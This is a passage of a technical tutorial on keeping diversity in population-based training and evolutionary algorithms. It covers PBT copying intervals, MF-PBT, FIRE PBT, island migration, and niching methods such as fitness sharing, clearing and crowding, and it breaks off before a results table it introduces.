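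Strategy retention compares a model before and after training. If S₀ is the set of correct strategies that the original model produced for a question and S₁ is the trained model's set,

retention = average of |S₀ ∩ S₁| / |S₀|

over the questions for which the original model had at least two strategies. Retention falls if training replaces old strategies with an equal number of new ones, a change that U@k could miss. But a strategy that drops from 60 answers in 128 to just one still counts as fully retained. Rare strategies also cause noise: one that appears with probability 1/128 will be absent from 37% of fresh sets of 128 answers, even if the model hasn't changed. Resampling the original model would show how much apparent loss is due to chance.

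A strategy can also count as correct by accident. Moussa and colleagues check a query by running it on one database, which doesn't prove that it would be right on others. For instance, one query might sort matches by goals and keep the top row, while another keeps every match with the highest number of goals. The two return the same result only if no matches tie for the most goals.

### Choosing a behaviour descriptor

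*Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) describes choosing a behaviour descriptor as crucial and challenging, and proposes learning one automatically by compressing behavioural data into a few numbers. This saves design work, but an engineer still has to check that the differences the descriptor captures are the ones that matter.

Lists of actions are easy to record, but they can be a misleading measure of diversity. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) give the example of a simulated football team with one idle player at the back. If that player acts at random, action-based measures give a high diversity score even though the team's strategy never changes. They also compare routes across a small grid. Measured by actions, two routes that both zigzag along the diagonal are 2.6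 apart, while a diagonal route and one along the edge are only 1 apart, although most people would consider the second pair more different.

Recording which squares each route visits is not enough either, because two routes with no squares in common count as equally different whether they run side by side or at opposite edges. Fu and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the visited states are:

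D(πᵢ, πⱼ) = E[g(d(s, s′))]

Here s and s′ are paired states from the two policies, d is the distance between them, g is an increasing function and E is the average over pairs. With the pairing that minimises the average of g(d), the two diagonal routes are 5.7 apart, and the diagonal and edge routes are 11.3 apart. One can check any descriptor in a similar way, by choosing three members whose differences are obvious on video and seeing whether the measured distances between them are in the right order.

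The best descriptor for measuring a population's diversity may be a poor one for guiding its search. Pugh and colleagues call a descriptor aligned with quality if finding new behaviours tends to lead to better ones. A robot's final position in a maze is aligned, since a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the goal, but the directions it faces are not. In the hardest maze, algorithms that searched for new direction patterns solved less of the maze than a plain search for fitness. They also did worse than algorithms that searched for new final positions, even when scored on the quality and diversity of directions. Searching with both descriptors was consistently among the best approaches. To test whether a descriptor is aligned, Pugh and colleagues suggest searching only for novelty in it and checking that this beats a search for fitness.

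The number of cells has to suit the size of the population. Measuring each foot's ground contact in tenths gives 10,000 cells for a four-legged robot, and a population of 40 can fill at most 0.4% of them. For a population that small, a few features with two or three levels each are more informative.

Measures of diversity in text and code can mistake differences in surface form for differences in strategy. Renaming a table in a query changes the text but not the method, so Moussa and colleagues derive strategies from the query's syntax tree, ignoring such names. They keep this measure separate from the descriptor that guides their search because the descriptor relies partly on labels from another language model, and a quirk in those labels could both steer the search and inflate the measured diversity. They expect the approach to be harder to extend to mathematical reasoning, where strategies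 often have no clear structure to extract.

### Lucky cells and bad solutions

Even with a good descriptor, noise can make an archive look more diverse than it is. Many algorithms evaluate each solution once and keep whatever looks best or newest, so they accumulate lucky results, as Flageat and Cully explain in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023). If 100 equally good walkers compete for one cell and the noise is normally distributed, the winner's recorded score will be 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. Noise in the descriptor inflates coverage. If one gait's foot-contact readings scatter over six cells, near-identical walkers can fill all six. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the result an illusory archive.

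The remedy is to evaluate every stored solution many more times, place it in the cell where it typically belongs and recompute the measures. Flageat and Cully use the median of 512 evaluations, whereas earlier work used the mean of 50. For a full grid of 1,024 cells, that is 524,288 evaluations, which is feasible in a fast simulator but rarely with large language models. The relative drop in QD-score after this correction shows how much of the original score was due to luck. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* calls this drop the QD-score loss. The drop is larger for some behaviours than for others. Flageat and Cully note that, when starting with the wrong leg raised, a hopping robot is more likely to fall than one that uses both legs equally, so a hopper may have been stored because it happened to start well.

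Bad solutions can also raise mean distance, the determinant and coverage as much as good ones. Forty walkers that each fall over in a different way can be further apart in behaviour than forty competent ones, and a population may lose much of this variety just by learning to walk. An engineer can separate useful diversity from failure by setting a minimum fitness, measuring only the members that reach it, and reporting how many do. Because the determinant and the mean distance depend on the number of members measured, it is best to compare samples of equal size across rounds.

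## Choosing how often and how widely models are copied

If a PBT population is losing diversity too early, the simplest remedy is to change how it copies models. An engineer can copy less often, replace fewer members each time, require stronger evidence before copying, train more members, or restrict which members may copy from which. Some of these changes reduce the copying of members that scored well by luck, and others stop the algorithm from acting on real but short-lived advantages.

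### How many members to replace, and on what evidence

In the earlier example of 40 members, where the bottom eight copy the top eight, one lineage takes over in about seven rounds if ranks are fixed and about 132 if they are random. If only the bottom four copy the top four, takeover takes about 11 and 277 rounds, respectively. Halving the number of members replaced each round roughly doubles the time to takeover by drift, but delays takeover by a member with a lasting lead by only about four rounds.

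A statistical test before copying has a more lopsided effect. The one that Jaderberg and colleagues used in some experiments, Welch's t-test, compares two averages without assuming that they are equally noisy. If member i is considering a copy of member j, and each has played ten episodes, then

t = (x̄ⱼ − x̄ᵢ) / √(sᵢ²/10 + sⱼ²/10)

where x̄ is a member's average reward and s is the standard deviation between its episodes. If both members have the same s, the denominator is 0.45s. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs t to exceed about 2.1, so member i copies only if j's average is higher by at least 0.94s. Among 40 equally good members, about one comparison in 40 passes by luck. That means about one copy per round instead of eight, and drift then needs well over a thousand rounds to leave a single lineage. But a member that is clearly better than the rest passes the test every time, and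 its copies can still fill the population in about seven rounds.

Scoring members over more episodes also reduces the effect of luck on their scores, but it doesn't reduce copying under PBT's usual rule, because the bottom fifth copy the top fifth however small the gap between them.

Adding members to the population takes more compute and doesn't reliably improve results. On a simulated humanoid, Doulazmi and colleagues found that going from 16 agents to 32 improved PBT greatly, but going to 64 made it worse. They suspect that a large population finds a high-scoring local optimum sooner and then stops exploring. With 80 agents, PBT improved greatly on a one-legged hopping robot but still did poorly on a two-legged walker.

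### Why short intervals make PBT greedy

PBT selects members by their current scores, so a shorter interval between copying steps makes it select for immediate gains over later ones, which researchers call greediness. Chebykin (2026) notes in *Efficient Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization for Deep Learning* that published PBT methods have divided training into anywhere from 20 to 200 rounds, with no discussion of the choice.

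Doulazmi and colleagues tested how a short copying interval affects a long training run. They trained 32 agents on each of five robot tasks in Brax, a physics simulator, and repeated every experiment with seven random seeds. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update changes the policy. PBT copied every million steps and tuned the learning rate and the entropy cost, which rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied. The random-search baseline also had 32 agents. The table gives the average of the middle half of the results, including those for their own method, multiple-frequencies PBT (MF-PBT).

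| Task | Random search, 50M steps | PBT, 50M | MF-PBT, 50M | Random search, 1B steps | PBT, 1B | MF-PBT, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

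After 50 million steps, PBT roughly matched or beat random search on every task except Humanoid. After a billion, it was behind on four tasks and about level on Hopper. The clearest example is Walker2D, where PBT gained 48 points over the last 950 million steps while random search gained nearly 3,700. PBT finished below a single agent with default settings, which scored 4,261.

The calculations for 40 members also apply to this population. With 32 agents and a quarter replaced each round, one lineage takes over in about six rounds if ranks are fixed and about 84 if they are random. With one round every million steps, all the agents would probably have shared an ancestor for more than 90% of the run.

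Doulazmi and colleagues attribute the failure to both hyperparameter collapse and diversity collapse. In hyperparameter collapse, agents with a lower learning rate score better at first because they settle into the solution they already have. Agents with a higher rate might find a better solution later, but PBT replaces them with copies of the low-rate agents at the next comparison. Repeated selection then favours still lower rates. PBT multiplied each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.25, and ten multiplications by 0.8 cut a learning rate to 11% of its starting value. This can happen in as few as ten million steps, or 1% of the run. In one PBT run on Humanoid, the reward stopped improving after 340 million steps. Humanoid has strong local optima, such as running on one leg, and an agent that starts to change such a gait loses reward at first.

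To isolate diversity collapse, Doulazmi and colleagues gave every agent the same default settings for the whole run, so copying could change an agent's weights but not its learning rate. They compared these agents with 32 that trained independently with the same settings. PBT could still fall behind the independent agents, and hyperparameter collapse cannot explain that.

On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, though, copying without tuning beat independent training. PBT did worse on these two tasks when it also tuned the settings, which Doulazmi and colleagues take as evidence of hyperparameter collapse. Part of that drop could instead come from the starting settings, which were random for the tuned agents and sensible defaults for the others. The experiment also compared only scores, not behaviour, so it supports diversity collapse only by elimination.

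A longer interval between copying rounds helped by itself. Doulazmi and colleagues ran PBT with intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, and most of the versions with longer intervals beat random search. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. With an interval of 50 million, a billion-step run has only 20 rounds, and if ranks were random, about four of the 32 founders would still have descendants at the end. Longer intervals also slow early learning, because weak agents survive longer and good settings spread later.

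### Four groups with different intervals

MF-PBT uses four copying intervals at once. It divides the 32 agents into four subpopulations of eight, which copy models every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively.

1. **Rank.** It sorts the group's eight agents by average reward over 512 episodes. The top two are winners, the next two are survivors, the next two are open to migration and the last two are losers.
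2. **Copy within the group.** Each loser takes the weights and settings of a winner, with the settings slightly altered. The survivors carry on unchanged.
3. **Compare with outsiders.** The algorithm sorts the agents of the other three groups and compares the best of them with the first agent open to migration. If the outsider scores higher, it replaces that agent, and the next-best outsider faces the next one. If not, the agent stays.
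4. **Decide what to import.** If the outsider comes from a slower group, the replaced agent takes its weights and its settings. If it comes from a faster group, the agent takes only its weights, and gets its settings from the best winner in its own group.

The asymmetry in the last step protects the slow groups from hyperparameter collapse. Suppose an agent in the fastest group reaches a high score by cutting its learning rate to almost nothing. A slow group may benefit from copying its weights, but copying its learning rate too would stop the group from improving on them. When a slow agent beats a fast one, it is a sign that the fast group has settled too early, so the fast group copies both the weights and the hyperparameters.

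MF-PBT had the highest score on all five tasks at both 50 million and a billion steps. By the end of training, it also matched or beat PBT with each of the four single intervals, and it learned faster on most tasks. Migration between the four groups also mattered. Results were worse when Doulazmi and colleagues removed it or always copied settings along with weights.

The choice of intervals still matters. Intervals of 6, 12, 24 and 48 million steps did slightly better on Hopper and Walker2D but much worse on Humanoid. MF-PBT also gives alternatives more time to improve but doesn't preserve them indefinitely. Weights can migrate in both directions, so one lineage could still spread through all four groups. Even without migration, a member with a lasting lead could fill a group of eight in about four rounds, or 200 million steps in the slowest group.

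Doulazmi and colleagues also saved the 16 best agents seen so far and returned them to the population every 50 rounds. This helped on Hopper, where PBT's performance sometimes dropped sharply and the saved agents let it recover. On Humanoid, the saved agents soon all belonged to the same local optimum, so returning them added nothing new.

### Selecting for the rate of improvement

Dalibard and Jaderberg proposed FIRE PBT for the same problem. It is designed to predict long-term performance instead of waiting for it. The method assumes that if two networks perform equally well and train with similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

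In its simplest form, the method has two subpopulations and extra workers called evaluators. The first subpopulation runs ordinary PBT on the current score. To judge a member of the second, an evaluator copies that member's weights, takes the settings of the best member of the first, and trains. The faster the evaluator's score rises, the fitter the member is judged to be.

Using an evaluator can keep high learning rates in the population. A network training at a high rate often has a mediocre score that jumps once the rate falls. Ordinary PBT would discard the network before the jump, but an evaluator measures the jump directly.

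Weak networks tend to improve quickly, so the method compares evaluators' progress only from the point where their scores are equal. Suppose one evaluator starts at 60% accuracy and reaches 66% in 2,400 steps. If another starts at 55%, later passes 60%, and reaches 64% in the 2,400 steps after that, the first wins by two points. If an evaluator's curve is also significantly better than that of the member whose settings it borrowed, that member copies the evaluator's weights. With 12 pairs of measurements, the evaluator must be ahead in at least 11 to pass the significance test. This is weaker evidence than 11 wins in 12 separate trials, because successive scores of one network are not independent.

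Dalibard and Jaderberg tested FIRE PBT by tuning the learning rate of an ImageNet classifier, with 50 workers, 18 of them evaluators. They then trained new networks using the schedules that PBT and FIRE PBT had found. PBT's schedules gave 71.7% accuracy and FIRE PBT's gave 76.5%, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. FIRE PBT also beat PBT and random search on two simulated robots, in three runs of each.

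Doulazmi and colleagues call the assumption about improvement rates quite strong. They left FIRE PBT out of their comparison because they could not readily reproduce it. Neither FIRE PBT nor the reinforcement-learning algorithm in its robot experiments had public code. They also found key details missing, including how to smooth the training curves, although Dalibard and Jaderberg do name a smoothing method. Repeating the ImageNet experiment would have taken 200 days on a specialised AI processor. The table of robot results therefore does not show which of the two methods is better.

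### When greed helps and when it hurts

*To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) reimplemented FIRE PBT and compared it with standard PBT and three Bayesian variants (PB2, PB2-Mix and BG-PBT). The Bayesian variants fit a statistical model to past changes in score and choose the settings that look most promising for the next round, while leaving some room to explore, instead of changing copied settings at random.

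This makes them greedier. Let Fₜ be the score after round t of a run with T rounds. The final score is the starting score plus the gain from every round:

F_T = F₀ + (F₁ − F₀) + (F₂ − F₁) + … + (F_T − F_{T−1})

PBT would reach the best final score if it could choose the settings for all rounds together, but it has to choose one round at a time. Suppose a network starts at 50. A low learning rate takes it to 65 in the first round and 70 in the second. A high rate takes it only to 60 in the first round, but a low rate then takes it to 76. A greedy algorithm, which maximises each round's gain, picks the low rate both times and finishes six points lower. The original theory for the Bayesian variants did not account for this difference. Chebykin and colleagues show that as these variants get better at their task, their results approach those of the greedy schedule, which may not be the best.

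The effect of greedy selection depends on the task, and no variant was best both where it helped and where it hurt. When the methods tuned only the learning rate of a classifier for clothing images, BG-PBT led after about 5,000 training steps and PB2 after about 10,000. Standard PBT later overtook both, but by then FIRE PBT was already ahead. On Hopper and Humanoid with 100 rounds, BG-PBT did best on one task and PB2-Mix on the other. FIRE PBT did poorly and needed about ten times as many evaluations as the other methods.

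Training length probably explains much of the difference between the results on Hopper and Humanoid and those of Doulazmi and colleagues, who found that PB2 consistently fell behind random search in the long run. The runs in the five-way comparison lasted 150 million steps, and in the billion-step experiments PBT still looked competitive on most tasks at 50 million. An engineer who tests a copying interval on a short run may therefore choose one that fails on a long run.

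The same three researchers later automated the choice of interval in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025). They report that, with eight members, standard PBT did best on Humanoid with an interval of a third of the run, scoring 7,398, compared with 6,832 for an interval of 1%. On Hopper, it did best with an interval of 3.3%, scoring 1,674, compared with 863 for the longest interval.

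Their method starts with an interval of 1% of the training budget. When progress stalls, it restarts the population and doubles the interval. At each restart, half the members get new random weights, which brings in new lineages. The other half start from the best weights, multiplied by 0.2 and mixed with a little noise. Across eight tasks, the method beat standard PBT, PB2, PB2-Mix and FIRE PBT, even when each of those used the best of four intervals for each task, which took four times as much computation. BG-PBT scored slightly higher under those conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers kept the restarts but held the interval constant, performance fell substantially, so the restarts alone do not explain the gain.

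### Islands and migration

Evolutionary search has long used a related design, the island model. Each island is a subpopulation that evolves by itself and sends copies of selected members to its neighbours at a fixed migration interval. The topology defines which islands are neighbours. Its diameter is the length of the shortest route between the two islands that are farthest apart, which limits how fast a solution can spread. With 16 islands, the diameter is 15 for a one-way ring, 8 for a two-way ring and 1 if every island is linked to every other. If migration happens every ten rounds, a solution needs 15 migrations, or about 150 rounds, to reach the last island in the one-way ring, while one migration is enough in the fully linked design.

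Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, describes a problem designed to show when such communication is essential. A solution is a string of zeros and ones, divided into blocks that the search must complete from left to right. Within a block, the score rises with the number of identical digits at the start, so 1110… and 0001… both score three. But zeros stop adding to the score after a certain number, and the search can move to the next block only when the current one is all ones. A search that starts collecting zeros scores as well as one collecting ones until it reaches the limit. By then it can escape only by changing many digits at once, which is extremely unlikely.

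At each block, a single population drifts towards either ones or zeros, with about equal chances. With ten blocks, its chance of drifting towards ones, the correct value, every time is about one in 1,024. Among a hundred isolated islands, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about 9%. If the islands communicate, those with ones can overwrite those stuck on zeros before the next block, so a wrong turn is no longer permanent. With suitable communication intervals and topologies, the number of generations the islands need almost certainly grows no faster than the square of the string's length. With high probability, one large population and isolated islands both need exponential time.

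If migration happens before the zeros reach their limit, a wrong choice can spread as easily as a right one. Migration also copies the digits of later blocks, which makes the islands alike. The islands then need time apart for random mutations to make those digits differ again. Otherwise, they may all make the same choice at the next block.

That problem was designed to favour communication. On some other problems, migration only adds risk. Sudholt's example is finding a route that uses every edge exactly once in a network of two loops joined at one point. A simple search that reaches the junction takes a wrong turn with probability one third, and then needs time of order m⁴ instead of m³, where m is the number of edges. If four islands search separately, the chance that all of them take the wrong turn is 1 in 81. But if they migrate too often, the turn taken by the first island to reach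 the junction can spread to the rest before they take their own, and almost all the benefit of using several islands disappears. On this problem, islands that never migrate do as well as islands that migrate rarely.

Unlike these models, PBT also trains its members by gradient descent, so the proofs don't give an interval for training neural networks. They do show why isolation and communication can each fail. Groups have to stay separate long enough for their differences to show up in the scores, but exchange members often enough for a successful group to help the others.

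### What each symptom suggests changing

Two control runs, random search with the same number of members and PBT with all settings fixed, make the symptoms easier to interpret. Both should last as long as the planned run, since greedy selection may do little visible harm early on.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| PBT leads early, but random search overtakes it | The interval is too short | Lengthen the interval, or add groups that copy less often |
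| Learning rates fall early and scores stall, but PBT with fixed settings keeps improving | Hyperparameter collapse | Lengthen the interval, and let slow groups import weights without settings |
| PBT with fixed settings does worse than independent training | Diversity collapse | Copy less often, replace fewer members, or restart some members with new weights |
| Founders vanish while ranks reshuffle every round | Copying by luck | Test for a significant difference before copying, or replace fewer members |
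| Founders vanish while the same members stay on top | Real leads that may be short-lived | Lengthen the interval; more members or a stricter test will help little |
| Separate groups soon behave alike | Too much migration | Migrate less often, or link each group to fewer others |
| Some groups stay stuck while others improve | Too little migration | Migrate more often, or add links |
| Weak members survive for long periods and early learning is slow | The interval is too long | Shorten it, or add a group that copies more often |

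A population of eight is too small to divide into useful groups, so restarts with a growing interval are more practical. None of these changes will help if members behave alike even without copying, as the 32 independently trained walkers did. The engineer then has to reward members for behaving differently or make them compete mainly with similar members.

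## Niching: fitness sharing, clearing and crowding

Under ordinary selection, every member of a population competes with every other. A hopping walker that covers 40 metres loses its place to a strider that covers 100, even if all the other walkers already stride. Niching methods make members compete mainly with others like themselves, within a region of solution or behaviour space called a niche. A hopper that has a niche to itself can stay in the population while it improves.

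### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing keeps everyone in competition but makes similar members divide their fitness. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, credit the original idea to John Holland and an improved version to Goldberg and Richardson, who published it in 1987. A sharing function measures how much two members overlap:

sh(d) = 1 − (d/σ)^α if d < σ, and 0 otherwise

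Here d is the distance between the members, σ is the sharing radius, and α, usually 1, sets the shape of the curve. With α = 1, identical members overlap fully, members half a radius apart overlap by half, and members a full radius apart do not overlap. The shared fitness of member i is

f′ᵢ = fᵢ / Σⱼ sh(dᵢⱼ)

The sum includes member i itself, so it is roughly the number of members in i's niche. If the seven striders are identical, each has a shared fitness of 100/7 ≈ 14.3, while the lone hopper's fitness stays at 40.

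That advantage shrinks as the hopper's copies multiply. Suppose 30 members sit on two peaks of height 10 and 5, more than a radius apart. With n₁ members on the high peak and n₂ on the low one, their shared fitnesses are 10/n₁ and 5/n₂. These are equal, at 0.5, when n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 10. If 25 members are on the high peak, they get 0.4 each and the other five get 1.0, so selection moves members back to the low peak. Without sharing, members on the high peak would always have fitness 10 and those on the low peak 5.

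Some selection rules reach this balance better than others. Sareni and Krähenbühl had the best results with stochastic universal selection, which gives each member a number of offspring as close as possible to its share of the total fitness. With tournaments, the number of members on each peak kept fluctuating, and some peaks were empty at the end of short runs. PBT's usual rule would overshoot the balance. With 21 members on the high peak and nine on the low one, the shared fitnesses are 0.48 and 0.56. The bottom six members, all on the high peak, would copy members on the low peak, making the split 15 and 15. The next round would reverse the change. If members copied one at a time, with the scores recalculated after each copy, the split would settle at 20 and 10.

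Chance can also empty a niche. If an algorithm fills 30 places at random from ten equally good peaks, any given peak has a 4.2% chance of getting no members in that generation. With 100 places, the chance is 0.003%. The thesis *Niching methods for genetic algorithms* (Mahfoud, 1995) derives lower bounds on the population size that sharing needs to keep a given number of niches with a chosen probability.

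Sharing is also sensitive to the scale of the scores. Adding 100 to both peaks changes the balance from 20 and 10 to about 15 each, although the solutions are the same. Negative rewards, which are common in reinforcement learning, reverse the effect. A member with a reward of −100 in a niche of five gets −20, so it gains from being in a crowded niche. An engineer has to shift such rewards above zero first, and the size of the shift affects how many members each niche holds.

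### Clearing

Clearing gives a niche's whole fitness to its best members and nothing to the rest. Pétrowski introduced it in 1996 in *A clearing procedure as a niching method for genetic algorithms*. Its two parameters are the clearing radius σ and the capacity κ, which is the number of winners a niche can hold.

1. **Sort** the population from fittest to least fit.
2. **Pick a winner**, the fittest member that the procedure has not yet processed or cleared.
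3. **Clear its niche.** Going down the list, let the next κ − 1 uncleared members within σ of the winner keep their fitness, and set the fitness of all others within σ to zero.
4. **Repeat** from step 2 until no members remain.

For example, five walkers might have fitnesses of 10, 9, 8, 5 and 4, with left feet that touch the ground 50%, 55%, 65%, 90% and 80% of the time. With a radius of 20 percentage points and a capacity of one, the first walker clears the second and third. The fourth is 40 points away from the first, so it wins its own niche and clears the fifth. The fitnesses become 10, 0, 0, 5 and 0. With a capacity of two, the second and fifth walkers would also keep their fitnesses. If the capacity equals the population size, clearing has no effect.

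In *A New Selection Operator Dedicated to Speciation* (1997), Pétrowski recommends a capacity of one. He also warns that if ordinary selection then chooses among the winners, the low peaks will lose their members to the high ones. Giving every winner the same number of offspring made premature convergence rarer in his experiments. In *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (2016), Hughes writes that, ideally, sharing fills peaks in proportion to their height, while clearing fills them evenly. On the peaks of height 10 and 5, clearing would ideally place 15 members on each.

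### Crowding

Crowding changes which member of the population a new solution replaces. In De Jong's original 1975 version, a new solution replaces the most similar member of a small random sample. If the sample contains nothing from the new solution's own niche, the new solution replaces a member of another niche. Sareni and Krähenbühl blame such replacement errors for the method's limited success.

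Mahfoud's remedy, deterministic crowding, makes children compete with their own parents. If two parents produce two children by crossover (mixing parts of both solutions), the algorithm pairs each child with a parent so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible. A child replaces the parent it is paired with only if the child is fitter. Without crossover, each child can replace only its one parent, so a population of 40 keeps all 40 founding lineages. This is much like training 40 agents independently, because no lineage benefits from what another has found.

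Pétrowski compared clearing with Mahfoud's results for the other two methods. The table gives the average number of fitness evaluations each method needed to find every peak. The clearing results are for the version that gives all winners equal offspring.

| Test function | Clearing | Sharing | Deterministic crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 peaks on a plane | 1,000 | 13,000 | over 1,500,000 |
| 32 best peaks among millions of lower ones | 12,000 | over 1,500,000 | 100,000 |
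| Isolated peaks surrounded by low fitness | 14,000 | over 1,500,000 | 1,300,000 |

The gaps are large, but the set-ups differed. Pétrowski's algorithm replaced a tenth of the population with random solutions in each generation and found niches by clustering instead of using a fixed radius. Mahfoud combined his methods with hill-climbing, and his totals include the hill-climbing evaluations.

### Speciation in NEAT

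NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, evolves both the weights and the wiring of neural networks. A newly added connection often lowers a network's score until evolution has tuned its weight, so ordinary selection would discard most new structures early. NEAT protects them by sorting networks into species, using the distance

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

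E and D count the connections that only one of the two networks has. E covers those that arose later than any connection in the other network, and D covers the rest. N is the number of connections in the larger network, W is the average weight difference across shared connections, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the importance of each term. NEAT numbers each new connection when it first arises and uses these numbers to identify the connections two networks share. A network joins the first species whose representative is within a threshold distance.

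The algorithm then divides each network's fitness by the size of its species and gives each species offspring in proportion to the total of its members' adjusted fitnesses. That total equals the species' average fitness before the adjustment, so a species' size doesn't affect how many offspring it gets. If two species average 10 and 5, they get 20 and 10 of the next 30 places, even if the second had only one member before. Networks compete with others in their species to produce these offspring.

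### The TwoMax test

Sudholt's survey compares several of these methods on TwoMax, a function with two equal hills. A solution is a string of n bits, each zero or one, and its score is the number of zeros or the number of ones, whichever is larger. With n = 100, a random string scores a little over 50, near the bottom of the valley between the hills. The all-zeros and all-ones strings both score 100, and the task is to find both.

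Each method modifies the same algorithm, which picks a parent at random from μ members, flips each digit with probability 1/n to make one child, and then removes the lowest-scoring member. In the table, "almost surely" means with probability approaching 1 as n grows.

| Method | Population size μ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Grows more slowly than n/log n | Almost surely loses a hill |
| No duplicate strings | Grows more slowly than √n | Almost surely loses a hill |
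| No duplicate scores | At most a fixed power of n | Almost surely loses a hill |
| Deterministic crowding | At most a fixed power of n | Finds both with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−μ) |
| Fitness sharing | 2 | Loses a hill more than half the time |
| Fitness sharing | 3 or more | Always finds both |
| Clearing with radius n/2 | At least κn²/4, at most a fixed power of n | Always finds both |

The methods that succeed take on average a number of generations of order μn log n.

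Suppose the algorithm has no diversity mechanism and the population reaches all zeros first. About 37% of mutations of that string flip nothing and so produce a copy. Mutations that improve members on the other hill are much rarer, so copies of the all-zeros string take over before any member reaches all ones. After that, reaching all ones would require a mutation that flips all n digits at once, which has probability 10⁻²⁰⁰ for n = 100.

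**Banning duplicate strings** fails because near-copies can also displace members still climbing the other hill. There are n strings that differ from all zeros in one digit, and each scores n − 1, which is enough to displace those members. A similar rule for neural networks would be even weaker, since a tiny change to one weight makes a network count as new. The ban can help if selection already protects both extremes. *Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis* (2024) proves that, on a different function, the ban is enough for NSGA-II, an algorithm that pursues several objectives at once, to find both all zeros and all ones with a population of as few as four.

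Under the **no duplicate scores** rule, a child replaces any member with the same score, even one on the other hill. Once the population has reached all zeros, its members spread back down that hill. A string with 90 zeros can step down by flipping any of its 90 zeros, whereas a string with 90 ones can step up only by flipping one of its ten zeros. Members on the hill whose top is reached first therefore produce more children at each score and gradually replace those on the other hill.

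In deterministic crowding, each lineage climbs independently and, by symmetry, reaches either top with probability one half. The chance that all μ lineages reach the same top is 2^(1−μ). For five members this is 6.25%, so they find both tops with probability 93.75%. This assumes that each lineage is equally likely to climb either hill. If each had only a 5% chance of climbing the second hill, five members would find both tops just 23% of the time, and the population would need 59 members for a 95% chance.

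Other forms of crowding are less reliable. In probabilistic crowding, the child and parent survive with probabilities proportional to their fitness. *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2018) proves that this method fails to find reasonably good solutions to TwoMax even in exponential time. Selection is too weak because a child scoring 80 beats a parent scoring 81 in 49.7% of cases. In restricted tournament selection, a child competes with the closest of w randomly chosen members of the population. *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2022) proves that this method finds both hills efficiently if w is large enough, but almost surely fails if w is too small.

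**Fitness sharing.** Here the distance between strings is the difference in their numbers of ones, and the sharing radius is n/2. Once two members have reached the same peak, they reduce each other's fitness enough for others to move away. For example, a population might contain four all-zeros strings of length 100 and a fifth string with ten ones, which produces a child with eleven. The shared fitness is 17.92 for each all-zeros string, 17.37 for the parent and 17.45 for the child. The algorithm removes the parent because its shared fitness is lowest, although its raw fitness is higher than the child's. The member farthest from the peak keeps moving downhill in this way until it crosses the valley and climbs the other side.

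**Clearing.** A radius of n/2 covers one whole hill. After the population reaches all zeros, every other member on that hill has zero fitness, so selection among them is random. Near the top, most mutations lead away from it, and these members wander off. The winner's own children pull the average back. If a is the average distance from the winner, *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2018) shows that the expected change in the population's total distance per generation is

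1 − a × [2/n + κ/(μ − κ)]

With n = 100 and κ = 1, the average distance from the winner stops growing at about 19 digits for 32 members and 49 for 2,500. A member must be 50 digits away to start a new niche. The proof requires κn²/4 members, or 2,500 here, because it covers the worst case, where all the cleared members sit together just short of that distance. In experiments the cleared members spread out and 32 members were enough, so Covantes Osuna and Sudholt think the quadratic requirement comes from their method of proof. They also prove that clearing fails if the population is much smaller than n, because the winner's descendants keep taking over before any lineage can get far enough away.

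In the same experiments, clearing let a much smaller population find both tops on strings of length 30. Without clearing, a population of 32 found both in at most 2% of runs, while one of 1,024 did so in at least 93%. With a clearing radius of n/2 and one winner per niche, a population of two found both in all 100 runs. However, this algorithm picks parents without regard to fitness, so cleared members can reproduce and explore. In Pétrowski's version, cleared members leave no offspring, and PBT would soon overwrite them, so the proof does not carry over to PBT.

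### When sharing fails

With only two members, sharing is too weak to push a member downhill. Two all-zeros strings of length 100 have a shared fitness of 33.56 each, while a child with a single 1 has 33.45, so the algorithm removes the child. About half of all runs start with both members on the same hill and end with both stuck at its top. Members that start on different hills can also end up on the same one. If one member scores 52 and the other scores 58 and then copies itself, their shared fitnesses are 20.0 and 20.7, so the algorithm removes the member that scored 52. Oliveto, Sudholt and Zarges (2019), in *On the benefits and risks of using fitness sharing for multimodal optimisation*, found that two members reached both tops in only 23% of 1,000 runs. Deterministic crowding with two members would be expected to do so in half.

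Producing several children at once can wipe out a whole niche. Suppose two members score 80 on opposite hills and produce three exact copies, one on the left and two on the right. The two strings on the left then have a shared fitness of 40 each, and the three on the right have 26.7 each. The algorithm keeps the best two, which are both on the left, so the right hill loses all its members because it had one more than the left. Oliveto and colleagues measured how often this matters on strings of length 100, and the table gives the percentage of runs that found both tops.

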